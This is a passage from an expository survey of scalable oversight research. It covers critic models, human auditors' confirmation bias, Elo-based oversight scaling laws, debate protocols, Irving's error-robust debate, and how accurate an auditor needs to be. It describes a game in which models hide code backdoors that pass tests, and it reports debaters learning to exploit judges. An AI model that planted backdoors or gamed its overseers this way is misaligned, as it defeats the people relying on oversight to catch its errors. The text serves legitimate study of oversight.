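Critiques that made more claims were more likely to contain both a real bug and an invented one. Contractors who edited the model's critique covered about as many real problems as the model alone and included fewer invented ones. They often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own, so a contractor and the model together would probably miss most of what the model missed alone.

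McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the improved labels, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better policy, but acknowledged that critics may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones, which a reward model could then learn.

### Research time and confirmation bias

An auditor who has already seen the answer may use extra time to look for support for it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with people who knew that an AI model was usually but not always right. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers.

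In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, chatting with a GPT-3.5 model for about seven minutes on each. The model had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants improved from 55% to 71%, but would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. Judging from their scores, they corrected the model in 72 of the 192 cases where it had been wrong and answered incorrectly in about 100 of the 576 where it had been right. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model itself had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40 others, participants had caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. A model that lied consistently, or was consistently mistaken, would give them fewer such clues.

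Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them made no significant difference to overall accuracy, though in an unplanned analysis it helped when the model was wrong.

The second experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4.

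| Group | People | Average accuracy | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw GPT-4's answer | 106 in both groups | 74% | 4 points |
| Saw GPT-4's answer and its research suggestions | | 73% | 6 points |
| Web research only | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The research suggestions didn't help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to be useful. Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong, and even when the researchers paid a \$15 bonus for most correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence whenever they found support for any part of an answer. An auditor of the two-hour paracetamol answer could likewise look up whether cold remedies contain paracetamol, find that many do, and trust the whole answer more.

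The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer were as accurate on average as those who did, but their scores varied more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The narrow spread in the other groups suggests that many people ended up close to GPT-4's answers, including its mistakes. If so, seeing the answer made them less independent without making them more accurate. Ten people are too few to be sure, but the best of them show that a skilled person with a search engine can be a much stronger auditor than the average participant.

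Raters who take more time also produce fewer labels. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the limits of human supervision, lists as an open question whether longer reflection still helps once we account for this.

Earlier results had been more encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model.

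This strategy can work well without any skill at checking the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a model gets 70% right both on those 40 and on the other 60. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they get 40 plus 42, or 82. If a later model also knows the 40 answers, it scores 82 alone and the person adds nothing. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this, because harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. It also found no such pattern on a second task, reading comprehension. In the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the researchers stress that their null results concern simple methods and provide little evidence about better ones.

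### Overseeing systems that keep getting stronger

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight fares as the gap in ability grows. They treat it as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and rate both with Elo scores, as in chess:

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_S - E_O)/400}}$$

Here $E_O$ is the overseer's skill at the game and $E_S$ is the system's. The overseer has a 50% chance of winning if their skills are equal, and a 9% chance if it is 400 points behind.

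The researchers had language models play four such games, then compared each model's skill with its general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. In one game, a model hid a backdoor in a program and another tried to spot it. As general ability rose, skill at planting backdoors rose faster than skill at detecting them, mostly because more of the backdoors worked, not because they were better hidden. In a debate game, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the better judges may have known more of the answers.

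Engels and colleagues then ask whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large gap. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step has to succeed. The table below applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both the overseer and the model it oversees.

| Steps in the chain | Success if the game favours neither side | Success if it favours the overseer by 400 points |
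|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

A chain helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight to begin with, and even then extra steps eventually do more harm than good. From the skills they measured, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight at a 400-point gap succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. A judge who picked a side at random would succeed in half of all debates, so the debate figure is only slightly better than chance.

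These numbers aren't reliable forecasts for real systems, because the researchers instructed models to act as adversaries instead of training them to, and treated each step as independent. A blind spot passed from one overseer to the next would break that assumption.

### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers before a judge, who picks the winner. If one copy defended the two-hour answer about paracetamol, the other could tell the judge to look at the interval on the packet. The judge would then need only to read one line, without having to know which detail to check. Debate works as intended only if exposing a false claim is easier than defending one.

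In theory, debate can greatly extend what a judge can check. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), an idealised judge of sufficiently long debates can certify answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation would take impossibly long. This result doesn't explain what models learn, which the paper argues a theory of oversight must also do.

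*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

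Debate can correct some shared misconceptions, but judges were still wrong 42% of the time on two-option questions. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to each other was riskier. In panels of similar judges, minorities who started out right abandoned their belief more often than minorities who started out wrong corrected theirs.

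Weaker AI judges gained less. Without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when debate helps model judges. One strong model solved a programming or logic problem, another copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model from the same developer judged whether the solution was right. Debate helped in three of five pairings, where judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only from the solver. It made no difference in the other two.

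Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking of their own after seeing a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But the critic was a copy of the solver, so an auditor can be useful without coming from an independent source, at least when it can point to something the judge can verify, such as a counterexample to a program.

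Training on the results of debates is a harder test of the method than using debates to reach a verdict, because debaters can learn what persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which debate training reduced exploitation of a flawed reward, and another in which it improved mathematical accuracy but debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such methods in production.

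### A judge who is wrong on an unknown fraction of questions

Suppose the judge is certain that two hours between doses is enough. The honest debater can point to the longer interval on the packet, but will still lose if the judge dismisses it as overcautious. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) asks how a debate could remain safe despite such errors when no one knows where they are.

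He models human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers questions without showing how. The oracle $H$ may answer the same question $x$ differently on different occasions. A procedure $M$ breaks a big question into many small ones and puts those to the oracle. Running $M$ in full would be impractical, so he uses debate as a shortcut to the answer $M$ would have given.

The shortcut is only as good as the procedure. Irving's first requirement is therefore that $M(H)$, the full procedure run with real human answers, would be safe. Asking the same question repeatedly deals with random errors. To deal with systematic ones, $M$ has to reach the conclusion through other questions that people get right. Irving considers this a lot to ask, and replaces it with a limit on how often people are wrong:

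$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[H(x) \text{ is wrong}\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ describes how often each question comes up, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest fraction of questions on which people may be wrong. The protocol must now be safe wherever the errors fall, as long as they don't exceed this fraction.

In Irving's proposal, Alice tries to prove a claim and Bob, who has an extra power, tries to refute it. Bob may choose up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all questions and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. If Alice's claim is false and depends on human mistakes, Bob can replace those mistakes with the right answers. If her claim is true, she needs an argument that survives even when Bob's replacements are false. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors.

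Suppose three separate arguments support a true claim, and each depends on a different 1% of questions. If $\varepsilon$ is 2%, Bob can defeat two of the arguments, and Alice wins with the third. If it is 3%, he can defeat all three, and she loses although she is right. A larger $\varepsilon$ protects against more human error, but means that fewer true claims can be established.

The protection also depends on which questions $\mu$ covers. People might be wrong on only 2% of the questions they ordinarily see, while trained debaters steer half their debates towards that 2%. Irving notes that developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but the limit on errors for those questions is still an assumption.

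A full list of the questions Bob has marked would also be impossibly long, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking that copy whether to reject each human answer. Sampling questions from $\mu$ would show whether the copy rejects too many answers. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set $\varepsilon$ by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that a developer can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a team with more expertise and time, and use them to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, the developer could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly.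 Irving conceded that this second option "isn't amazing".

The first answer relies on a stronger auditor, so like any other audit, it misses the mistakes the auditor shares with the judges. If the judges are wrong on 5% of questions and the expert team makes the same mistakes on 2% of questions, the team's answers will expose only the other 3%. The second answer gives the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the system is still useful, but people's actual error rate could be higher.

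Wei Dai also worried about rare topics. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program ever halts. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of questions about all programs, so Bob could rewrite every relevant answer. Questions about paracetamol are also a tiny share of everything people ask, so if $\mu$ covers all questions, Bob could overrule the pharmacist along with everyone else. Irving's reply did not address this. Measuring errors within each topic would limit Bob's power, but people are wrong far more often on some topics than on others, so each topic would need its own $\varepsilon$.

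*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also allows for human error, in a setting where one model has to convince a person who checks its claims. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person does the check incorrectly. Users of the method have to supply both rates.

### Checks against outcomes

Running a program provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. If the program returns the wrong total, a misconception shared by raters and auditors can't hide the failure. This is the strongest case for ending the regress, because a check against outcomes can remove errors that every available reviewer would miss.

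Elasky and colleagues could measure their judges' mistakes only because they had checks of this kind, and the tests they used for programming had themselves needed an audit. Other researchers had rebuilt those tests because the original ones passed too many wrong programs and failed too many correct ones.

A program can also pass every test and still be wrong. In Engels and colleagues' backdoor game, a successful backdoor had to pass the program's hidden tests and then fail on an input the attacker chose, and several models managed this. Training makes such gaps matter more, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests.

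Much of what people ask a chatbot to produce can't be checked by running it. Elasky and colleagues mention creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as areas where developers still rely on ratings from people or models. In its agenda, UK AISI assumes that an answer's quality is knowable in principle, perhaps from its consequences, even when judges can't see it right away. But consequences can be slow to appear and hard to trace back to the answer.

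Suppose, for illustration, that the two-hour paracetamol advice measurably harms one in 1,000 people who follow it. A developer who followed up 100 users would find no harm about 90% of the time. Following up 5,000 would reveal at least one case more than 99% of the time. If the developer instead asked people how they felt that evening, the two-hour advice might get better ratings because it brought relief sooner.

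Someone has to decide whether to measure liver damage or comfort, and a team that has never heard of a minimum interval may not think of the liver. A shared blind spot can therefore affect what the team measures. But the outcome can still surprise the people who chose to measure it, and each surprise can become a new test. A reviewer who shares the raters' misconception is much less likely to surprise them.

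### How strong an auditor has to be

An auditor and the raters can't share more errors than the auditor makes. If the auditor is wrong on fewer comparisons than the margin of error, its strength alone is enough to end the regress, even if the raters make all the same mistakes. In the earlier description-length example, the margin was about 1,300 wrong labels in 100,000. The next table shows how correlated the raters' and auditor's mistakes can be within that margin if a third party settles disputes correctly.

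| Auditor's error rate | Highest tolerable correlation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 |
| 3% | 0.20 |
| 2% | 0.26 |
| 1.3% or less | Any |

Strength and independence can therefore partly substitute for each other. If the auditor's label always replaces the rater's, the auditor's error rate must be 1.3% or less.

On hard questions, human auditors seem to fall far short of that standard. After 20 minutes of research, Recchia and colleagues' participants were wrong about a quarter of the time, and the people who judged Carro and colleagues' debates did worse. Both teams deliberately chose difficult questions, so error rates on ordinary comparisons should be much lower. But the auditor has to meet the standard again for each new version of the policy, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. A thorough set of automated tests is more likely to keep up than a person, since a developer can run it on every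 answer and extend it after each failure.

Even an auditor within the margin may leave a narrow bias in the data. If only 1,000 wrong labels remain, but all of them favour brisk advice about dosing intervals, a policy might answer well almost everywhere and still give the two-hour answer. An equally accurate auditor whose mistakes were unrelated to the raters' would probably leave fewer and more scattered errors, so the policy would have less of a pattern to learn.
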